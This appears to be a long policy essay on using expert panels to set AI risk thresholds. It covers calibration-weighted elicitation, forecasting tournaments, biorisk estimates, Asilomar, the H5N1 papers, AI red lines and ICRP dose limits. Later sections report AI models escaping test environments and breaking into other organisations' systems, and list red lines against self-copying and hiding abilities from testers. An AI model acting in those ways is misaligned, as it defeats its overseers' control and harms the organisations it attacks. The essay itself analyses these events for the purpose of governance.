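An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands or more. Even with three times the careful expert's information score, the overconfident expert would get less than 1% of the weight.

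Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, then applies the same weights to the target questions.

The method can give most or all of the weight to a few experts. When nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes, two of them received all the weight. In another study, *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of nine clinicians received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents, who are still in training, so an organiser who invited only eminent surgeons would have missed them.

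### Does the weighting work?

Most experts do badly when their calibration is tested. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies from 2007 to 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 established specialists had a calibration score above 0.05, a common cutoff in statistics. About a third scored below 0.0001.

Bad luck might explain some of these scores, but some experts really are better than others at judging what they don't know. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) took 49 studies and randomly swapped answers among the experts on each panel, 1,000 times per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

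Reputation is a poor guide to which experts perform well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record but not performance. This matters for studies that find experts partly through other experts' recommendations, as the Delphi study with 272 participants did.

To check whether the weights help on other questions, researchers usually calculate them from about 80% of the test questions and try them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies and, in the later set, in 42 of 49. The gain came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, performance weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

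Cooke and colleagues also compared how far different methods' estimates were from the true value. The usual method, a plain average of experts' best guesses, had a typical error 1.65 times as large as that of performance weighting. It gave 533 for the salmonella question. But combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights removed most of the excess error. An AI panel could therefore get much of the benefit of performance weighting by asking for ranges, even if it had no test questions.

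There is reason for caution about the main validation studies of Cooke's method, because Cooke co-wrote them and they score the method largely by its own formula. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objected to this scoring in an early comparison, which had also tested the method on the same questions used to set the experts' weights. Later studies avoided this reuse in their main result, but not in their comparison of typical errors.

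The usual ten test questions may also be too few. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the critics Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Test questions can be correlated too. If several of them concern oil prices in the same year, one price shock can make a good expert look bad on all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In some of the paper's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

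The largest gap in the evidence concerns the target questions, the ones the panels were held to answer. Researchers later observed the answers in only two of 45 early studies and in none of the 33 that Colson and Cooke reviewed. The method has a good record on questions that someone could check, but its users have to assume that this skill carries over to the target questions.

### Political experts and superforecasters

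The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked experts' forecasts against what later happened. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked them whether something, such as a country's defence spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same.

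The experts did little better than chance on average, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The experts journalists consulted most tended to be more overconfident.

These results count against choosing a panel by fame, but not against all expertise. Tetlock asked experts to forecast politics, often years ahead, where they get little clear feedback. But a virologist who estimates how often a laboratory procedure fails has seen it fail many times. Estimating how many people will try to release a pathogen is closer to forecasting politics.

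Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a competition to forecast world events. Its organisers called the most accurate participants "superforecasters". Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has tested AI experts and superforecasters in a similar way.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in groups and could then revise them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled so far.

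Four of these questions were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
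| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where both groups underestimated progress, and less accurate on climate technology, where both overestimated it. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

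Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. But individual forecasters were less accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, and there was no good evidence that even the group median beat it. Taking the median could not remove a mistake that most participants had made about AI.

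### Tying a capability to a yearly risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a later study from the Forecasting Research Institute, addressed a question much closer to what a regulator needs to know. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various capabilities.

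The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. The increase of 1.2 percentage points exceeds even the looser tolerance of 1 in 100 in the invented pathogen example.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate rose to 1.25%, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and DNA suppliers screened customers and orders. With these measures, the added risk was 1 in 1,000, which is within the looser tolerance but ten times the stricter one.

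*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result from historical cases and expert estimates. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a further study of attackers' operations also gave significant results. The two studies support each other less than they seem to if their experts relied on the same evidence.

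Most participants in the institute's study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had timed its safeguards to the forecast would have introduced them at least five years late.

### A laboratory trial with a surprise in the other direction

Experts can also expect too much of AI. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, others only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

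| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The trial was also limited. Its percentages work out to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it, too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and it used models from mid-2025.

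The two biological studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. AI could therefore cross a threshold based on written answers well before it poses the danger the threshold was meant to mark.

They also raise doubts about conditional estimates. Experts in the earlier study had estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The 77 forecasters answered after that had happened, and their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The groups and the definitions of an epidemic differed somewhat, and some people may not have known about o3's result. Still, a regulator who had tightened the rules because of the 1.5% estimate would have found that a similar panel no longer supported it.

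After seeing the trial's result, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts too, so part of this agreement may be imitation.

### The 2026 finding on benchmark progress

The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked them what score the best AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert said 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

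*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress on benchmarks. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving 5 of 15 problems. This is narrow evidence, because the set of problems is small and changes over time, but it fits the 2022 results. Some forecasts were better than the median, and a quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

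In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best figure at the time was an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

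Poorly worded questions can make forecast scores unreliable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that one survey asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, and that the institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose that description would answer 25%, but that is not the probability they assign to rapid progress.

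### What carries over to thresholds

Forecasts of capabilities can be scored within months, so an expert group that advises on thresholds could build a public record of its accuracy. Before each new model, its members could predict the results of specified tests, giving a range for each. Developers' unpublished results would make good test questions for Cooke's method, because the answers exist and outside experts don't know them. An independent body would need to choose the questions, because a company could pick ones that favoured the experts it liked.

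The record suggests that governments should not rely on predicted dates. It is safer to prepare safeguards early and let a test result trigger them. Where a trend is available, the expert group should have to show that its forecasts are more accurate than simply extending the trend.

Estimates of rare catastrophes can hardly be scored. Suppose one panel puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. After ten years without one, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour it by 20 to 1, and AI models would have changed greatly long before then.

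A regulator also cannot choose between long-term risk estimates simply by picking the people who forecast best in the short run. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the organisers had hoped experts and superforecasters would converge through discussion, but that on most risks they didn't.

An expert group can check more of a judgement by breaking it into parts. In the pathogen example, the group could use laboratory trials to check its estimates of the added chance of success at individual stages. Its estimate of the number of attempts would remain mostly guesswork. Colson and Cooke warn that expertise in prediction may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour. Risk tolerance cannot be scored because it is a value judgement.

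The best defence of experts is that somebody has to make these estimates, and the alternatives look worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as "probably the best that currently exist", while accepting that they may be wrong. A minister who refuses to use a number still acts on some guess about the danger, but nobody can inspect it because she never writes it down. Outsiders can't inspect a company's private estimate either, and the company has a conflict of interest.

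This reply is convincing when the alternative is an unrecorded guess or an informal committee, but less so when it is trend extrapolation, which has matched or beaten experts where there is a trend to extend. The reply also supports only structured judgement, in which experts give ranges, explain their reasons and accept scoring, none of which happens in an open letter with 300 signatures.

A large membership adds little to the case for an expert group. Most of Cooke's panels had between 4 and 21 members, and if the correlation between experts' errors is 0.1, 20 experts are equivalent to 6.9 independent ones and 300 experts to 9.7. A group of 300 could therefore split into 15 panels of 20, each with its own questions and mix of fields, with only a modest loss of accuracy on each question. The panels would probably do better in person, since Colson and Cooke report that experts performed worse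 in a set of remote studies for the World Health Organization, although the researchers could not be sure that distance was the cause.

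## When scientists set limits on their own field

In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to restrict some of their own experiments. Scientists and commentators have repeatedly looked to the meeting as a model, including for gene editing, as Botelho noted in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (2019). The meeting is the best-documented precedent for experts who want to set limits on AI.

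### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after other scientists raised concerns. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could discuss the dangers.

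*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the Asilomar meeting from tapes, archives and interviews. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major American funder of medical research, in 1975 and was responsible for the rules that followed the meeting. He is therefore not a neutral source, but he records plenty of unflattering detail.

Berg asked for suggestions and then drew up the guest list for the Asilomar conference himself. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, experts on its hazards, and others chosen by the session chairs. They did not seek official representatives from governments or scientific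 agencies. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

The participants knew much more about genes than about epidemics. When one working group proposed strict rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, who came from France, thought the meeting also lacked ecologists. A few more infectious disease specialists would probably have helped more than another dozen molecular biologists.

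*A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions that nobody could answer at the time: whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether moving genes between species was ethical, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. Participants at the Asilomar conference concentrated on the first. In his opening remarks David Baltimore, one of the organisers, set aside the engineering of people and the use of the technique in biological weapons. The programme listed "ethical and legal concerns", but the lawyers who spoke dealt mostly with regulation and liability.

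Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. They also never discussed the organisers' proposal for checking whether laboratories complied, so the organisers left it out of the final statement.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched types of experiment to levels of containment:

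| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate risk | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
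| High risk | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, growing more than 10 litres of a culture that can make harmful products | No experiments for now |

Like AI capability thresholds, these limits required stronger safeguards as the danger rose. They were easier to apply than AI thresholds because a researcher could usually tell which level of safeguards was required from the source of the DNA, without measuring the danger. But the participants had not derived the limits from a tolerable level of risk. Berg and colleagues expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and called their classification interim.

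The meeting's best idea was to use weakened bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for using bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, and one group worked late into the night to design a safer virus. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, so more research could go ahead.

The final vote was hurried. The organisers wrote a draft statement overnight and had until noon to get it approved. Berg called for a show of hands after the first lunch bell had rung. Stanley Cohen, whose own research was at stake, objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson, both of whom had signed the 1974 request for a pause. Anderson later said he had voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider the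 issues. The near-unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

The NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Most members of the committee that drafted them were biomedical researchers, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Institutions with NIH funding also had to set up local safety committees. Under NIH policy these must include at least two outsiders who represent the local community, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

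### The citizens' review in Cambridge

When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, it advertised a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected, and in June 1976 a local paper put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long picked fights with Harvard, then held hearings.

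The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a nine-member review board with no research scientists, though several members worked in public health. Scheffler describes a mix of clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist with ties to Science for the People.

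The council asked the board to judge the "hazards of experimentation to the citizens of Cambridge", especially to their health. The board acted as a kind of citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No experiment can literally meet that standard, and the board did not apply it literally. Its January 1977 report allowed most of the research to continue, with health monitoring for laboratory workers and restrictions beyond those of the NIH.

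The council turned the recommendations into law. It banned P4 research, required compliance with the NIH guidelines and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Baltimore, who had helped run Asilomar, soon complained to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed.

The board's members relied mostly on scientists for the facts, but they had the advantage of having nothing to lose from a ban. The board wrote that its membership had kept out the "empathy factor", meaning concern that institutions would lose funds or researchers if it decided against them. It also said "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle how to weigh the risks and benefits. But like the Asilomar participants, it declined to discuss the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, in its case because the council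 had not asked it to.

Cambridge's law also applied to companies. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge for its American site, even though the rules were stricter there than in most places. It wanted to be near the universities, and it preferred a settled law to the risk that a neighbouring town might still ban the work. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules, and Biogen helped the city revive them. It accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted a full annual review of its permit. One company's choice is limited evidence, but it counts against the claim that strict local limits always drive an industry away.

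### Did Asilomar succeed?

Asilomar's defenders have a good case. Scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, stopped some of their own work, and allowed it to resume about seven months later under rules that most laboratories could follow. The rules were also flexible. Scientists at a 1977 meeting concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria most laboratories used was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules starting at the end of 1978.

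The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence that Asilomar succeeded. Fredrickson argues that people judging the conference should ignore the outcome, because nobody could have known it in 1975. If the danger was always small, Asilomar made research slower and more expensive for little gain in safety. The participants may still have been right to be cautious, given what they knew.

Critics object that scientists defined the problem in a way that kept themselves in charge of it. Scheffler cites Herbert Gottweis's argument that the system of risk levels allowed technical criticism while keeping molecular biologists at the centre of regulation. People could use the system to dispute whether an experiment belonged at P3 instead of P2, but not whether a crowded city should host the laboratory.

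Fredrickson's account supports this criticism, although he admired the conference. On the third evening, lawyers warned the participants that they could face lawsuits and that government agencies might take over. He writes that the warnings "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that scientists could finish what they had started. The fear of outside control gave the participants a reason to agree quickly, though it does not make the containment levels wrong.

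The scientists did give the public some access by letting journalists record the sessions. Berg also reportedly invited Jonathan Beckwith, one of the biologists who signed the critical letter, but Beckwith did not attend. Krimsky later suggested that the organisers could have taken nominations from health organisations and consulted environmental and workplace-safety groups, but conceded that they would have risked losing control of the issues.

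Asilomar did better on credibility than on legitimacy. Its participants produced workable technical limits despite knowing too little about epidemics, but they had no authority to accept a risk for the people who lived near their laboratories. The Cambridge board was better suited to that decision. Its members were ordinary residents who spent months on the question and kept most of the scientists' system, which suggests that Asilomar's organisers had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

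Asilomar's limits were enforceable only because the NIH could make them a condition of its grants. A similar agreement among AI researchers would lack this backing, since private companies fund most frontier models.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside scientists and security specialists, whether journals should publish the results.

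In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought misuse could cause harm on an exceptional scale. On 30 March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board reversed its advice, voting 18–0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. Both papers appeared within three months.

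The majority decided that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die from it. Another reason was that the government had not found a workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them.

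The six dissenters had seen the same evidence as the majority. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication and that some of the experts who briefed the board had an interest in the outcome. If three members of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. An expert group's ability to change its mind in light of new evidence is a strength, but the close vote also suggests that the result depended on how members weighed a small chance of disaster against the benefits of open science.

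The board had no threshold to apply. It had to judge the papers after the teams had made the viruses, when it could restrict only the description. An AI developer has a similar problem if it decides on its safeguards only after training a dangerous model. The board did at least record its votes, so outsiders could see that a third of the members disagreed.

### Mirror life

Scientists acted much earlier in the case of mirror life. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

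No one could make a mirror bacterium at the time, and the authors thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work aimed at making one. Some of the authors had been interested in making mirror cells, and one, Kate Adamala, gave up her research on them.

This limit is a red line because it rules out even mirror bacteria with built-in safety features. It is unusually precise about complete organisms, but less so about the steps that lead to one. Chemists already make mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists argued over which steps toward a mirror organism the limit should cover. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could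 help make those drugs but would also bring a living mirror cell closer.

The warning did not bind anyone by itself, but its chances of success are fairly good, because few laboratories could do the work and most depend on grants. Researchers also lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because nobody has built a business on them. AI scientists have none of these advantages.

### The red lines of 2024

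Some leading AI scientists from China and the West have also proposed limits together. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on a set of red lines. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) mentions bans on AI that copies or improves itself and on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. The red lines also covered AI that seeks power, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own or hides its abilities from its testers.

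The limits name particular abilities, which makes them more useful than a general appeal for safety, but their wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes the ban on an AI system improving itself without explicit human approval. If a model rewrote its own training code and an engineer approved each change after a ten-second glance, that might satisfy the wording of the ban while defeating its purpose.

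The scientists' 2024 statement set a red line at cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm, but it gave no figure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether they crossed the line depends on what counts as serious, and the statement didn't specify who should decide that.

The participants came by invitation and their statement lists only supporters, so readers cannot tell how many of their colleagues disagreed. The statement did not bind any company or government. In September 2024 the group called for governments, philanthropists and companies to fund independent research into better technical checks on AI (Fortune, 2024). This was a sensible next step, since a red line is of little use if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it.

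### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A larger and more varied group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel Prize winners, former presidents and ministers, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The actor Stephen Fry also signed, so not all the signatories were experts.

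The signatories did not say what the red lines should be. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) lists examples connected with the Call, such as banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, carrying out mass surveillance or copying itself without human involvement. Only the last of these concerns what a model can do. The first two restrict what people may use AI for, and a government could break them with a fairly weak model.

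Leaving the limits open probably made it easier to get so many signatures. An economist worried about unemployment and a biologist worried about engineered pandemics could both support the idea of red lines without agreeing on a specific one. The survey by Schuett and colleagues found similar support for a limit with no number attached. But the Call's organisers left the hardest part, defining the limits, to governments and gave them 15 months to do it.

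The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the Call. Jackson points out that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had supported an earlier statement that AI risk was a global priority, and that Elon Musk had signed a 2023 letter in favor of a six-month pause. Unlike those documents, the Call was a request for binding rules. The companies' leaders may support only voluntary limits, or they may have had other reasons not to sign, including the Call's lack of detail.

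The Call set out a possible route to binding rules. Governments would draft the red lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, international meetings would endorse them, and countries would then negotiate a treaty. Scientists would have a narrower and more defensible role than they had at Asilomar, because governments would choose the limits.

### The letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 scientists published another open letter, after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the letter asked organisations to keep "cyber-capable" models disconnected from the internet (air-gapped) at first. It also asked governments and experts to create an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. It asked developers to report containment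 failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

News outlets gave different numbers of signatories, probably because more people signed as the week went on. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200, CNA about 400, and dpa-AFX 463 from 34 countries. By 19 October the list had 499 names, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Nobody reported how many scientists saw the letter and decided not to sign, so the number of signatories doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

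Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a member of the Canadian prime minister's new AI advisory council, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. Signatories in such positions may influence policy more than the letter does.

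The letter is more precise than the Global Call about what developers should do. An inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet. It is less clear which models the rule covers. InfoCom describes them as models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, but many models can do this to some extent, so the rule needs a cut-off.

One of the tests involved in the incidents, ExploitGym, could help to supply it. OpenAI's models escaped while taking this test, which asks AI agents to turn 898 real software weaknesses into working attacks. A regulator could require an air gap for any model that succeeds on at least 90 of them, about a tenth. Experts could say what a model with that score would likely be able to do to a hospital or a power company. Choosing 90 rather than 9 or 300 would also require deciding how much risk to accept.

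How burdensome the rule is depends on how long "at first" lasts. Keeping a model offline during testing is a fairly small burden. But the letter also covers organisations that deploy such models, and a company can't sell an online service from a computer with no internet connection. If the new international body took years to agree on its standards, a temporary precaution could become a ban on selling these models online. Supporters would need to say whether they intend that.

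Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not signs of existential risk. There is evidence for the engineering explanation. Anthropic found three break-ins in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, and they happened because a partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

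LeCun's explanation is a better argument against alarm than against an air gap. If engineers sometimes leave a connection open by accident, requiring them to close it and check is a good remedy. According to InfoCom, the signatories blamed poor security practices as well as the models' behaviour. They disagree with LeCun more about what the incidents mean for the future, and a rule on test environments can be adopted without settling that question.

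The scientists thought that voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord, were not enough, but Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models. This was close to what the scientists wanted, but it was still only an idea. The letter did not oblige any developer to disconnect a model.

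### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call's deadline is 31 December 2026. Its supporters chose an early date because waiting would leave less room for effective action, according to CoinGeek's *Over 200 leaders, experts demand global 'red lines' for AI use*. Governments are very likely to miss the deadline. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the Call, were still asking for a new international body. In November OpenAI was still proposing that developers agree on a first common limit.

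The United Nations has announced a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but neither imposes an enforceable limit. Transformer predicted in 2025 that American opposition would make binding rules unlikely. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan criticised many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct.

Governments could still issue a joint declaration before the end of the year. It would not meet the Call's standard unless it came with agreed tests, people to carry them out and penalties for developers that fail them. Even the biologists, who had detailed rules and a willing funder in a single country, took 23 months to go from requesting a pause to the NIH guidelines.

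## Standing expert committees and the evidence on capture

A standing committee can revise its limits for decades, whereas the scientists who sign an open letter usually disperse afterwards. The best-known example is the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose limits on radiation doses appear in the laws of most countries. It is a registered charity with no power over any government. According to ICRP's *Governance*, it now has about 350 experts from around 40 countries, and that is about as many as the groups that might set AI thresholds would have. Its governing body, the Main Commission, chooses its own members.

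### How the ICRP reached its 1990 dose limits

The Main Commission had 13 members when it adopted new limits in November 1990. Its chairman worked at Argentina's atomic energy commission and its vice-chairman at a French nuclear research centre. Three members came from the United States, two from Britain and none from Africa.

The members started with an estimate of the danger. A chest CT scan gives a radiation dose of roughly 7 thousandths of a sievert (7 mSv). In 1977 the ICRP had estimated that a dose of one sievert gives a person a 1% chance of fatal cancer. Its 1990 estimate was 5% for the whole population and 4% for workers, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011).

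The estimate rose because survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan were developing more solid tumours as they aged. In the 1977 model, radiation added cancers independently of the natural rate, but the new data fitted a model in which radiation raises that rate by a percentage. Natural cancer rates climb steeply with age, so the new model predicted many more deaths late in life. This part of the work was scientific, and later data could show it to be wrong.

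The members then had to decide how much risk a worker should bear. They calculated what would happen to someone who received the same dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Yearly dose | Lifetime chance of death from the radiation | Average loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 1.8% | 0.2 years |
| 20 mSv | 3.6% | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 5.3% | 0.7 years |
| 50 mSv | 8.6% | 1.1 years |

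The members now thought the existing limit of 50 mSv a year was too high. They chose a limit that would keep the dose over a full working life to about one sievert. A worker could receive an average of up to 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

Thirteen people who had chosen one another decided that 3.6% was tolerable and 5.3% was intolerable. This was a value judgement, because nothing in radiation biology puts the limit between those figures. The ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) openly states that the framework of protection has to include "social as well as scientific judgements".

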